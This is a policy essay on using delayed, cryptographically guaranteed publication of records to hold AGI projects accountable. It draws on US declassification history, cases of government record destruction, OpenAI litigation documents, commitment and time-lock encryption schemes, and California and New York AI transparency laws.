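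Agreement with human reviewers is a poor measure of how well declassification software works. If reviewers release 99% of a set of old documents, a program that releases everything will agree with them 99% of the time and miss every real secret. The agreement rate doesn't show how many dangerous pages the software would release, which agencies need to know, or how many harmless ones it would withhold, which the public needs to know.

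Human decisions are also a doubtful standard. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said, "Three-quarters of what I read that was classified shouldn't have been." Software trained on overcautious decisions will learn the same caution and could apply it to millions of pages.

AI might even lead to new reasons for secrecy. Under the 2009 order, officials can classify a collection of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something damaging. Human reviewers rarely have time to compare a memo with thousands of other documents, but an AI system could make that comparison and flag connections that nobody had noticed. Agencies would have a fair argument for withholding some of these documents, since a foreign intelligence service could run the same search on whatever they publish. But almost any document might reveal something damaging when combined with enough others, so the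 test could justify withholding nearly everything.

The Freedom of the Press Foundation expects a central, automated system to make it harder for human reviewers to delay the release of records that no longer need protection. Whether it does depends on who decides how cautious the software should be. If each agency sets its own threshold, automation will save time without changing who controls the outcome. Even then, automated review would make it harder for agencies to blame long delays on a shortage of staff.

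### Britain shortened its rule

In 2010, Britain passed a law requiring government departments to transfer historical records to the National Archives normally after 20 years instead of 30. An official review had recommended 15 years. Departments processed two years' worth of records each year for a decade, starting in 2013, to avoid having to handle all the extra records at once.

With the same discount factor, this raises the share of the original incentive that remains after the delay from 21% to 36%. An official who makes a decision at 45 may also have to answer for it at 65 instead of 75. But the shorter rule has some of the same weaknesses as the American one. Departments can get permission to keep sensitive records for longer, the intelligence agencies have broad permission to keep theirs, and a file can remain closed even after it is transferred.

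### Whether officials believe the deadline

This evidence shows that agencies take the American deadline seriously enough to prepare for it. They started reviewing files they had ignored for decades, and they ask for exemptions in advance because they expect secrecy to lapse if they do nothing. The evidence doesn't directly measure what officials expect when they write something down, but an official who writes a routine memo in one department can reasonably expect it to come out eventually.

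Someone who writes a sensitive intelligence memo has good reason to expect it to stay secret past its scheduled release date. The agency that wrote the memo can apply to keep it secret, other agencies can object to its release, and a president can support them. Two presidents from different parties let a legal deadline for releasing the Kennedy files pass. FOMC members, by contrast, see transcripts come out on schedule every year without anyone having to argue for it.

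Release doesn't have to be certain to deter people, but it has to be more certain when the lag is longer. In the same example, a five-year rule would still deter people who thought release was only 39% likely, provided someone could still punish them. A 25-year rule would fail even if release were certain. An AGI project that copied the American system's exemptions could therefore weaken even a five-year rule, particularly if its leaders could decide which of their own records were too dangerous to publish.

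## Records that are never made, destroyed or hidden to avoid embarrassment

People who expect publication can change the record instead of their conduct. In the earlier example of the hidden test result, the prospect of publication after five years was enough to deter hiding it, because the expected loss was 62 and the gain was 30. But if the person arranges the hiding in unrecorded corridor conversations, the chance that a true record comes out might fall from 80% to 20%. The expected loss is then about 15, so hiding the result is worthwhile again unless avoiding the record adds a further loss of about 15. That further loss includes the trouble of working without notes and any punishment for the evasion.

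Much of the best evidence about such behaviour comes from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE). President Clinton appointed its 14 members, all private citizens, in January 1994 to investigate experiments the US government sponsored between 1944 and 1974. He ordered agencies to give the committee any relevant document, secret or not. The committee identified nearly 4,000 experiments but, according to its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*, could find only fragmentary data on the great majority.

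### Missing notes and disappearing messages

ACHRE concluded that the government "did not routinely undertake to create records" that would let people understand its secret programmes later. For example, a military panel that helped plan the presence of troops at atomic tests left only summary minutes, although a related committee kept verbatim transcripts. Officials also kept confidential files in case veterans claimed compensation for radiation exposure, but decades later none of the three departments apparently involved could work out exactly what the files had contained.

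Poor records can mislead even official investigators. In late 1993 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported 13 deliberate government releases of radiation into the environment. After agencies searched their files again, ACHRE put the number at several hundred.

Most of the gaps probably have innocent causes. ACHRE's *The Records of Our Past* attributes the great majority of losses to the routine disposal of old papers. But agencies had often also lost their lists of what they had destroyed, so nobody could tell a routine loss from a deliberate one. ACHRE wanted the government to keep such lists permanently. The government thought this impractical because there would be so many of them, according to the Department of Energy's *Openness in Government*. However, the president told agencies to keep all records of classified experiments on people.

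People can also talk where no record is kept, as FOMC members may do before their meetings. At Google, a leading AI developer, the internal chat system deleted messages after 24 hours unless staff turned the history on, and the company trained staff to avoid words that would look bad in an antitrust case. When Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google in such a case in August 2024, he said he was taken aback by the "lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". He imposed no penalty for the missing messages because they would not have changed his finding that Google had broken the law.

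Critics of a project's leaders may also avoid leaving records. In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote a 52-page memo for the company's independent directors in which he accused the chief executive, Sam Altman, of a pattern of lying. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had sent it as a disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. A rule that every message must be preserved could silence people in his position if the leaders could read the archive before it was published.

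### Files the CIA destroyed

Richard Helms, one of the CIA officers whom the House task force accused of misleading investigators about Oswald, had staff destroy most of the MKULTRA records in 1973, when he was head of the agency. MKULTRA was a programme begun in 1953 to find ways of controlling human behaviour. Its researchers gave LSD to people without telling them, and an Army scientist, Frank Olson, died a week after one such dose.

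ACHRE's *Summary of Agency Records Retrieval* reproduces Helms's explanation to a Senate committee in 1975. He said that the programme was over and that destroying the files would spare outsiders who had helped the CIA "follow-up questions, embarrassment, if you will".

Fear of embarrassment had also affected the CIA's conduct. In 1963 its inspector general recommended ending drug tests on unwitting people, and Helms argued for continuing them. When he later explained why they had stopped, he cited the high risk of embarrassment to the agency as well as the "moral problem". The same fear therefore contributed to the end of the tests and, ten years later, to the destruction of the evidence.

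MKULTRA became public despite the destruction, because other papers survived and Congress investigated the programme in the 1970s. But the inspector general's 1963 report had listed radiation among the methods that MKULTRA could investigate, and the loss of the files made it harder for the CIA to show that it had not run radiation experiments on people under the programme. In 1995 the CIA concluded that it probably had not. ACHRE found no evidence against this, but neither it nor the CIA could check the missing files.

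In November 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes, mostly of the detention and interrogation of Abu Zubaydah, a terrorism suspect. Jose Rodriguez, who ran the agency's clandestine service, gave the order. According to an internal email that the government later released, Rodriguez believed that any anger over the destruction would be nothing compared with the reaction if the public saw the tapes.

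A special prosecutor, John Durham, investigated the destruction. In November 2010, as the usual five-year limit for bringing charges ran out, the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone for it. The people responsible therefore faced fairly minor consequences for destroying the record.

In 2007, newspapers revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. This led Senate staff to examine the written cables describing the interrogations, which the CIA still had. Their work grew into the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report on the CIA's treatment of prisoners.

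### The plutonium injections

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) preserved its embarrassing records but kept them secret. From 1945 to 1947, doctors working for the AEC and its predecessor, the Manhattan Project, injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to learn how the body retains and excretes the metal so that they could protect the workers who handled it, and nobody expected the injections to help the patients.

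ACHRE found it unlikely that the patients had consented to such an experiment. The evidence against consent was strongest at Rochester, New York, where apparently none of the patients knew what was happening. A Chicago researcher later recalled telling patients that the substance was "not necessarily" for their benefit, which wrongly implied that it might be. Plutonium can cause cancer ten or twenty years after exposure. The Chicago patients all seem to have been dying, but elsewhere doctors had misdiagnosed some patients, and a few lived for more than twenty years. ACHRE could not establish whether the plutonium had harmed anyone.

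In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, formerly the Manhattan Project's deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a report on two of the Chicago patients. He thought it contained nothing the declassification rules protected. The AEC took over from the Manhattan Project on 1 January 1947, and in February one of its declassification officers refused. According to ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction*, the officer wrote that the "coldly scientific manner" of the report would have a very poor effect on the public. Without proof of consent, the government and the researchers could also face "a devastating lawsuit".

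The AEC turned this into a general policy in a memo of 17 April 1947 from Colonel O. G. Haywood. He wanted officials to withhold any document about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify such documents as secret. He also wanted them to raise the classification of three reports already submitted for release, and to check whether any copies had left the project. He did not mention national security. He exempted documents about medical treatment, and officials soon narrowed the policy to experiments in which researchers had deliberately put materials into people's bodies.

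That month Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, set rules for future experiments. The research had to offer some hope of helping the patient, and two doctors had to certify in writing that the patient understood and agreed. In November, Wilson also required the patient's "informed consent in writing". None of the 17 plutonium injections before April met these conditions. The eighteenth patient, Elmer Allen, was injected in July 1947. Two doctors recorded that they had explained the experiment and that he had agreed, but ACHRE doubted that they had told him the injection could not help him.

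Under the new rules, the AEC would then declassify a report on an experiment only if the researchers had met the conditions, so it kept secret the reports that showed the worst conduct. When the Argonne National Laboratory asked again about the plutonium reports in July 1947, the laboratory's directors saw no danger to the national interest in releasing them. The AEC refused because the injections had not been for treatment. Robert Stone, a doctor, had also asked the AEC to release his research. The Spokesman-Review reports that Wilson told him all reports on human experiments should stay secret "except where the experimenter is the subject".

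According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), public relations and insurance staff at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) reviewed medical reports before release until at least April 1949. In 1948 the insurance branch warned that one paper might "arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees. In public, AEC officials said that secrecy should go no further than national security required. One of them denied in a letter that the human experiments existed. Jonathan Moreno, who worked for ACHRE, said at a meeting covered by The Harvard Crimson that the official was either misinformed or "simply covering up".

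A full account of the injections, written in 1950, became the basis of widely used plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not obtain it until 1971. In 1973, AEC officials arranged medical tests on two survivors without telling them why. They also falsely told the families of dead patients that the follow-up concerned past medical treatment. News of the injections came out in the 1970s and again in a congressional report in 1986, but they became a national scandal only in late 1993, when the *Albuquerque Tribune* identified several of the patients. An official declassified Haywood's memo in February 1994, almost 47 years after it was written.

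In November 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million in compensation for 12 people whom doctors had injected with plutonium or uranium. The Roanoke Times (1996) reports that 11 of the 12 were already dead, so most of the money went to their families. Taxpayers bore the cost, rather than the officials who had hidden the reports.

The doctors who gave the first injections worked in a secret wartime project and had little reason to expect publication, so the case can't show whether a release date would have stopped them. Once publication became a real possibility, officials wrote better rules for future research and hid what had already been done. The rules had limited effect, partly because the AEC hardly circulated them, even among its own researchers. From 1953 to 1957, researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital and the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory injected uranium into 11 patients,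 including an unconscious man whose identity they never learned.

AEC officials wrote unusually frankly about why they kept these secrets, probably because they didn't expect outsiders to read the files soon. If they had expected release in five years, they could have cited national security instead, and ACHRE would have found it much harder to prove that the exemption was a pretext. Even so, the declassification officer who feared a lawsuit may have written one sentence for later readers, adding that the doctors had probably obtained consent, though the report didn't mention it. ACHRE found no basis for this and suggested that it might have been worded carefully to leave a useful paper trail. But the officer may have been sincere, since one of the Chicago doctors said in 1974 that patients had given some form of oral consent.

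The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that around 1950 Atomic Energy Commission officials told researchers that some medical information was not secret but should still be kept from the press and public. A rule that released only classified files on schedule would miss such information.

### Do people write less when outsiders can ask for the files?

These cases became known because something had gone badly wrong, so they don't show how common such behaviour is. Studies of freedom of information laws are more useful for judging that. These laws let people request government records, usually without waiting years, and officials have long complained that the laws discourage frank writing.

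Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London studied the British law, which took effect in 2005, for their 2010 book *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK*. They interviewed officials, surveyed people who had made requests and analysed press coverage. They found little evidence that the law had made officials' advice less frank or their records worse. In 2012 a House of Commons committee heard former ministers and senior civil servants argue that the law did have a chilling effect. The committee could not conclude with any certainty that they were right.

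*In Search of the Chill* (2003), by the Canadian archivists Kerry Badgley, Margaret Dixon and Paulette Dozois, compared government records from before and after Canada's access law came into force in 1983. It found little sign that the law had changed how officials kept records.

Both methods could miss some evasion, because officials who avoid writing things down may not admit it to an interviewer, and archivists can't read unwritten notes. But if officials had largely stopped keeping proper records, the archivists should have noticed. Government departments can't function without records, and officials may find it hard to defend a decision later if they have no record of it.

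Serious evasion can still happen in a few offices while most people keep records as before. In 2015 Elizabeth Denham, then the information commissioner of British Columbia, reported that the province's political staff had deleted emails that people were entitled to request. One of them later paid a fine of 2,500 Canadian dollars for misleading the inquiry. In an AGI project, evasion in a few offices may matter more than average behaviour, because a handful of leaders would make the decisions that outsiders most need to understand.

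Delayed publication might have a weaker effect than these laws, because people would have years to leave their jobs before the public read what they wrote. But it might have a stronger effect if the project promised to publish its deliberations in full. Freedom of information laws usually let governments withhold much of their internal advice, so the British and Canadian officials may have expected their frankest papers to stay private. People on the project could not expect that, so they would have more reason to keep their deliberations off paper.

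### OpenAI's early emails and a private journal

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public some of the founders' private discussions of who should control AGI. Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it $38 million. He later accused Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. Musk first sued in February 2024, and both sides then published old emails to support their cases.

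In January 2016, Sutskever emailed Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied "Yup". The public knew OpenAI as a project that meant to share its research. OpenAI released the exchange eight years later to show that Musk had agreed. In September 2017, during an argument about a possible for-profit company, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that OpenAI's aim was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". He objected to a structure that could let Musk become a dictator and asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation. That email became public about seven years later, in November 2024.

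Brockman's journal was more damaging to OpenAI. According to index.vn, a news site, it entered the case under seal in October 2025 and became public in January 2026, just over eight years after the entries from late 2017. Brockman had written about changing OpenAI's structure and about his own wealth. In one entry he worried that professing commitment to the nonprofit would have been a lie if OpenAI became a for-profit company three months later. *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reports that Brockman defended his reservations in court and testified that he had never promised Musk he would keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

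Nothing suggests that Brockman expected anyone else to read the journal. The writers of the emails probably knew that a court could demand them one day, but Sutskever's bluntness suggests that he wasn't thinking about it. If OpenAI had promised in 2015 to publish its records, these people might have taken more care over what they told donors and the public. They might also have used the telephone for the argument about dictatorship, which would have left no written record.

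The documents had little legal effect. After a three-week trial, the jury deliberated for two hours on 18 May 2026 and decided that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose, because the claims fell outside a three-year time limit.

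A five-year lag would outlast this time limit for suing, just as it can outlast the one for criminal charges. Courts sometimes start the period for suing only when a person knew, or should have known, about the wrong, so records that reveal something new could still support a claim. But Musk's suit failed even though Brockman's most damaging entries had been secret, because the jury thought Musk had known enough to sue earlier.

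The damage to reputations is harder to measure. Fortune (2026) observed during the trial that the case had brought further scrutiny of Altman's leadership just as OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Yet the company was worth $852 billion at the time of the verdict, according to The Washington Times (2026), and Brockman was still its president when he testified.

The public saw these papers because one of the founders had become a rival with enough money for a long lawsuit. Most people harmed by an AGI project won't be able to afford one, and a lawsuit mainly brings out what one side or the other finds useful. With a fixed release date, publication would not depend on a rich plaintiff. But the rule would probably cover only the organisation's own records, whereas a court could order Brockman to hand over a private journal.

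## Making later release hard to falsify or cancel

People who want to escape later judgement can leave things out of a record, alter it, destroy it or stop its release. A guarantee of publication therefore combines four promises, and each needs different tools:

- The record is complete. This depends on duties to write things down, automatic logging and inspectors who check samples. Cryptography helps very little.
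- Nobody has altered it. Cryptographic commitments, which are short published codes, let outsiders detect changes.
- A copy survives. This takes several independent holders, backed by penalties for destruction.
- The public can read it in the end. A law, a group of trustees who share a key, or encryption that opens at a set time can each provide this.

Together the four conditions determine p, the chance that a true record comes out. If each has a 90% chance of holding, given that the others hold, p is about 66%. In the earlier example of the hidden test result, a five-year rule deters only if p is at least 39%. If there is only a 30% chance that anyone wrote the result down, p can't exceed 30%, so the rule won't deter however well the records are protected.

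### Committing to a record without showing it

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code. A common one, SHA-256, produces 32 bytes. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. Suppose a safety board wants to fix the minutes of a meeting:

1. The secretary generates a random value, r, of 32 bytes and joins it to the minutes, m.
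2. The secretary runs both through the hash function H and publishes the result, c = H(r, m), perhaps in a newspaper.
3. The project keeps m and r secret.
4. On the release date the project publishes both, and anyone can hash them again to see whether they produce c.

The random value r prevents outsiders from guessing the secret. Without r, if the secret were a single vote, an outsider could hash "approved" and "refused" and see which one matched. With r included, there are 2^256 possibilities to try for each word.

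The code also proves that the minutes existed when the code was published. Anyone who wants to falsify them has to do it before then, without knowing which details later readers will care about. But a dishonest project could publish codes for two versions, one in which the model passed its test and one in which it failed, and later reveal the more convenient one. The rule should therefore allow only one numbered code per meeting and, if the project can't produce minutes that match a code, treat that as evidence of a missing record.

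### One code for a million log entries

An AI system's log may have millions of entries, and publishing a code for each would be clumsy. The project can instead use a hash tree to publish a single code, called the root, for the whole log. It hashes each entry with its own random value, joins the resulting codes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only the root is left.

If the log has four entries, A to D, the project can prove that C was in it by revealing C, its random value, the code for D and the joint code for A and B. An outsider hashes C with its random value, combines the result with D's code, combines that with the joint code for A and B, and checks that the final result matches the root. Each doubling of the log adds one code to the proof. A log of a million entries needs 20 levels, because 2^20 is 1,048,576, so the proof for each entry is 20 codes of 32 bytes, or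 640 bytes.

If part of a log is dangerous, the project can release the harmless entries with proofs and withhold the rest. If it also publishes the codes for all the entries (about 32 megabytes for a million), readers can count how many it has withheld. If the project releases a withheld entry decades later, readers can check that it is genuine.

A hash tree covers only what the project puts in it, so it can't detect omissions, such as an unrecorded conversation, or lies in the records themselves. Numbering the entries makes gaps visible, but people who control the computers could delete an entry and renumber the others before the root is published. Publishing a root every few minutes would leave them less time to do so.

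### Splitting the key among trustees

A cryptographic commitment doesn't force the project to publish its records. The project can destroy them and accept the embarrassment of never opening the commitment. To prevent this, it could encrypt the archive, give copies to many institutions, and split the key among n trustees so that any k of them can decrypt the archive.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method of splitting a key in 1979. When k is 2, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each trustee receives a different point on the line. If the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, the trustees hold 10, 13 and 16. Any two can draw the line and find 7, but countless lines pass through a single point. For larger k the line becomes a curve,

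f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + a₍k−1₎x^(k−1)

where s is the key and the other coefficients are random. Any k points fix the curve. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that fewer than k trustees learn nothing at all about the key.

Losing a decryption key is a serious risk even for experts. The International Association for Cryptologic Research required the keys of all three trustees to decrypt the result of its 2025 election, so that no two could collude. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his key, and the association had to nullify the election, according to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. NDTV reports that any two of the three keys will be enough in future.

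The table shows the effect of such a change if each trustee has a 10% chance of losing their key share or refusing to use it, and a separate 10% chance of helping someone open the archive early.

| Trustees needed | Chance that the archive stays shut when due | Chance that enough trustees would open it early |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 5 of 9 | 0.09% | 0.09% |

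These figures also assume that the trustees fail independently, which is doubtful. A government that can threaten five of the nine can open the archive early or keep it shut, so no more than four should live under any one government. The trustees also shouldn't all be friends of the project's leaders. Trustees can't tell whether an encrypted file contains the promised records or random noise, so an inspector has to compare the contents with the published codes before the project seals the file.

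One advantage of trustees over automatic locks is that they can recognise when an event has happened. Gwern points out in *Time-lock encryption* that it is hard to imagine how a purely mathematical scheme could detect an assassination and decrypt files in response. The same is true of a trigger such as the first deployment of a model, because somebody has to decide whether it has happened.

### Encryption that opens with time

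In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) looked for a way to send a message that nobody, including the sender, could read before a chosen time. In their puzzle, the sender multiplies two large prime numbers to get n. Anyone who wants to open the message starts with 2, then squares the number and keeps the remainder after dividing by n, t times in a row. The final number unlocks the message.

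With n = 253, for example, the sequence runs 2, 4, 16, 3, 9, 81. Each step needs the previous answer, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. The sender can take a shortcut using the factors of 253, 11 and 23. For three squarings, the sender calculates 2^3 = 8, takes the remainder after dividing by (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220, which is still 8, and then works out 2^8 = 256, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 253. The shortcut saves years when there are trillions of squarings.

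In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle of this kind for a time capsule at MIT and expected it to take about 35 years to solve. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer, solved it in April 2019 after three and a half years of computing, according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. The puzzle needed about 80 trillion squarings, so his computer did roughly 720,000 a second. He used one core of a home PC and beat a rival team by about two weeks (ScienceBlogs, 2019).

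A time-lock puzzle therefore guarantees an amount of work rather than a date. The designer of a five-year puzzle has to predict the fastest chip anyone will use to solve it. If chips are ten times as fast as predicted, the archive will open after six months. If nobody runs the computation for the years required, it will never open. Rivest set a replacement puzzle in 2019 that should take at least 15 years, but a project that wants its records published on a particular day needs a more exact method.

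A network of servers can help keep an archive encrypted until a set date. *tlock*, by Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler, describes a system that uses the League of Entropy, a group of organisations whose servers jointly publish a digital signature of a new round number every few seconds. A project picks the round that will fall on its release date and encrypts the archive using that round's number and the network's public key. On that date, the network publishes the round's signature as usual, and this works as the decryption key. drand (2023), which develops the software, announced in March 2023 that the main network supported this method.

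The servers never receive the archive, and their operators needn't know it exists. The operators can't block its release without withholding a signature that everyone else is waiting for. This makes them harder to pressure than trustees who know what they are guarding.

Timelock encryption with drand still relies on the network's operators. If enough of them collude, they can produce future signatures and open the records early, according to drand's *tlock* documentation. If they shut the network down before the release date, they may never produce the signature needed to open the records. The main network has run only since 2020, and its operators also maintain it for other purposes, so relying on it for a 25-year lag would be risky.

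### AI attacks on cryptography in 2026

All these tools except key splitting depend on some calculation being too hard for an attacker, and AI systems have begun to test such assumptions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks found with its Mythos Preview model, one on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and one on a shortened version of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting files. Neither attack affected systems in use. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) explains that the AES attack covers seven of the cipher's ten rounds, and thinks it may be more significant that Mythos found nothing stronger.

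Working with AI agents, Naskrecki found flaws in eight published cryptographic designs (*AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, August 2026). One was a commitment scheme whose codes can be opened to any message, so a project that used it could publish a code today and later "prove" that it had committed to whatever document it liked. The scheme does not use ordinary hashing, and its failure is a good reason to choose an old, simple method that many people have tried to break.

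On 2 December, the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official post-quantum standards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid.

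Outsiders have had to guess which algorithms are affected. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. He advised assuming that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older families of public-key cryptography, is affected. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda suspects that the smaller elliptic curves are affected. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, doubts that the NSA's wording shows this, because the agency's earlier guidance already recommended the larger curves.

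For delayed publication, the consequences differ from tool to tool:

- Hash commitments look safe. One of the post-quantum standards rests entirely on hash functions, so a weakness in the usual ones would probably have affected it.
- Shamir's key splitting doesn't depend on any hard calculation. But a project that sends the shares over the internet may protect them with one of the weakened methods.
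- Time-lock puzzles use the same kind of number as RSA. Anyone who can find its two prime factors can take the sender's shortcut, so a fast way to factor would open the archive at once.
- The League of Entropy's signatures use elliptic curves. They are of a special type, and nobody has said publicly whether the weaknesses extend to it. If they do, an attacker might be able to open every file that relies on the network.

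If a hash function starts to look weak, the project can hash the record and its old code with a newer function and publish the result, as long as it does so before anyone can forge the old code. A newer cipher can't protect encrypted copies that have already spread. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted files, hoping to read them later. An institution that gives out copies of an encrypted archive is relying on the cipher, and whatever protects its key, to stay secure for the whole lag.

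### Laws, archives abroad and penalties

A statute is harder to cancel than an executive order, because only Congress can repeal it. The Presidential Records Act of 1978 is a useful test of this because it also delays publication. It makes White House papers public property and lets people request them from five years after a president leaves office, although some can stay closed for up to 12 years.

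In 2026 the Justice Department declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional in a memo, without asking Congress to repeal it. The American Historical Association's *AHA Files Lawsuit to Defend the Presidential Records Act* says that this could block access to hundreds of millions of records. The administration argues that the papers belong to President Trump (Johnson 2026, *Do Americans own the president's papers?*). The association and a watchdog group sued, and a court blocked the policy. The government appealed, and the appeal judges pressed its lawyers hard in October (Hallas 2026, *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*).

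The law has helped so far because outsiders could enforce it in court, which they can't do with the order on classified records. But it worked only because somebody sued and judges were willing to act. An AGI project's records might be so secret that nobody outside would know of a violation. Exceptions can also undo a statute, as the repeated postponement of the Kennedy records showed.

Depositing copies with an independent archive protects them from the project, and a foreign archive also puts them beyond the reach of the project's own government. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in Luxembourg, under a treaty that gives them protection similar to an embassy's. However, Estonia did this to protect its data from attack, and it can still delete the copies. A deposit meant to restrain a government would have to prevent it from deleting them. For classified records, Congress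 would probably have to authorise the deposit. The foreign state shouldn't be able to read those records, so the archive could hold them in encrypted form while trustees in several other countries held the key.

Penalties for destroying records work better alongside commitments. US law allows up to three years in prison for wilfully destroying federal records, but it doesn't generally cover a private company's own papers, and it can be enforced only if someone notices that a record is missing. Suppose the person who hid the test result can cut the chance of release from 80% to 20% by destroying the file. A penalty imposed five years later has to be worth about 190 units to deter this if there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone notices the loss, but only about 19 units if a published code makes discovery certain. Both figures assume that prosecutors are still able and willing to act.

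### Against a government that can change the rules

A government that controls the courts and the police can repeal the statute, pardon whoever destroyed the files and imprison trustees at home, but it can't withdraw a hash that thousands of people have copied. It also can't easily recover encrypted copies held abroad or stop servers in other countries from publishing signatures. It could still pressure the host states, and a government with a decisive lead in AI might succeed, or might hack enough trustees to get the key.

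Even the best safeguards protect only records already in the archive. Once leaders no longer fear anyone, they can turn off the logs and stop publishing codes. The archive would still cover the earlier period, when they were recruiting helpers and could have failed. This may matter most to the helpers, who would know that their leaders could not alter or delete their early messages.

Making sealed records harder to destroy could also worsen the danger Kokotajlo described, that leaders with something to hide will try to keep power. Leaders who can quietly destroy the evidence may settle for that instead. This is another reason to start sealing records before a project's leaders have much to hide.

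### When nobody can stop a dangerous release

The same locks would also prevent a responsible government from stopping a release that had become dangerous. A method that seemed harmless when the project sealed it might help someone build a weapon five years later.

The December discoveries show how hard it is to choose a safe release date. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact timelines. They plan to move their own systems to safer cryptography by mid-2027, but Hurst notes that military and intelligence agencies may have to keep equipment running for decades. An irrevocable commitment to release the methods on a fixed date would therefore be reckless. The timelines are probably much less sensitive once the most important systems have moved. Ferris (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI confirm weaknesses in internet crypto*, remarks on how strange it is to have to trust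 a warning that outsiders can't read. The companies' statement contains no hash of their findings and timelines. Including one would have reduced the need for trust, because readers could have checked any later account against it.

Whether a lock should be irrevocable depends on what is inside. Suppose a technical archive has a 1% chance of containing something whose release would do 1,000 units of harm, so the expected harm from an irrevocable lock is 10. Suppose also that officials with the power to cancel release would always catch the danger, but have a 50% chance of abusing the power to hide misconduct, which would do 10 units of harm. The expected harm from letting them cancel is 5, so the lock should be revocable. For the minutes of a board meeting, the chance of dangerous content might be 0.01%. The expected harm from release is 0.1, which is less than 5, so the lock should be irrevocable.

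A project can encrypt technical files differently from minutes and votes. It could put technical files under two layers of encryption, so that opening them requires both the network's signature and five of the nine trustees. The trustees couldn't open the files early even if they all colluded, and they could refuse to open a file that still looked dangerous on the release date. For minutes and votes, the project could make two separately encrypted copies, one that opens with the signature and one that opens with the trustees' key. A government that wanted to suppress these records would have to block both ways of opening them. Having two ways to open them also raises the risk of early release, but that risk is more tolerable for minutes than for weapon designs.

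Someone still has to sort the files before the project seals them. Leaders could abuse the sorting by adding a dangerous technical detail to embarrassing minutes, so that the whole document goes under the revocable lock. Inspectors would need the power to move such details into a separate file.

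## What an AGI project would record, when it would publish and who would decide

Codes, trustees and timed encryption can protect a record only after someone has decided what to write down and when to release it. The law already requires AI developers to keep some sensitive records, and a few outside evaluators can read others, but neither arrangement includes a promise to publish the secret parts later.

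### Laws that preserve secrets without opening them

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. They can black out whatever they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and "retain the unredacted information for five years".

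Companies can delete a redacted passage after five years, about the age at which the Fed releases its transcripts, and they never have to publish it. Legislators could turn this retention duty into delayed publication by adding one sentence that requires release when the five years end. The requirement would still be narrow, because the duty covers only documents that companies had to publish in some form anyway, which excludes board minutes and AI logs.

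The law requires a company to publish a report on a model when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party, so a company can use a model internally for months without publishing one. About every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Both these summaries and reports of serious safety incidents are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish yearly figures on incidents, but only in anonymous, combined form.

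New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles the Californian law. The New York State Senate's text has the same grounds for redaction, the same five-year retention period and a similar exemption from public records requests, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours rather than California's 15 days. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

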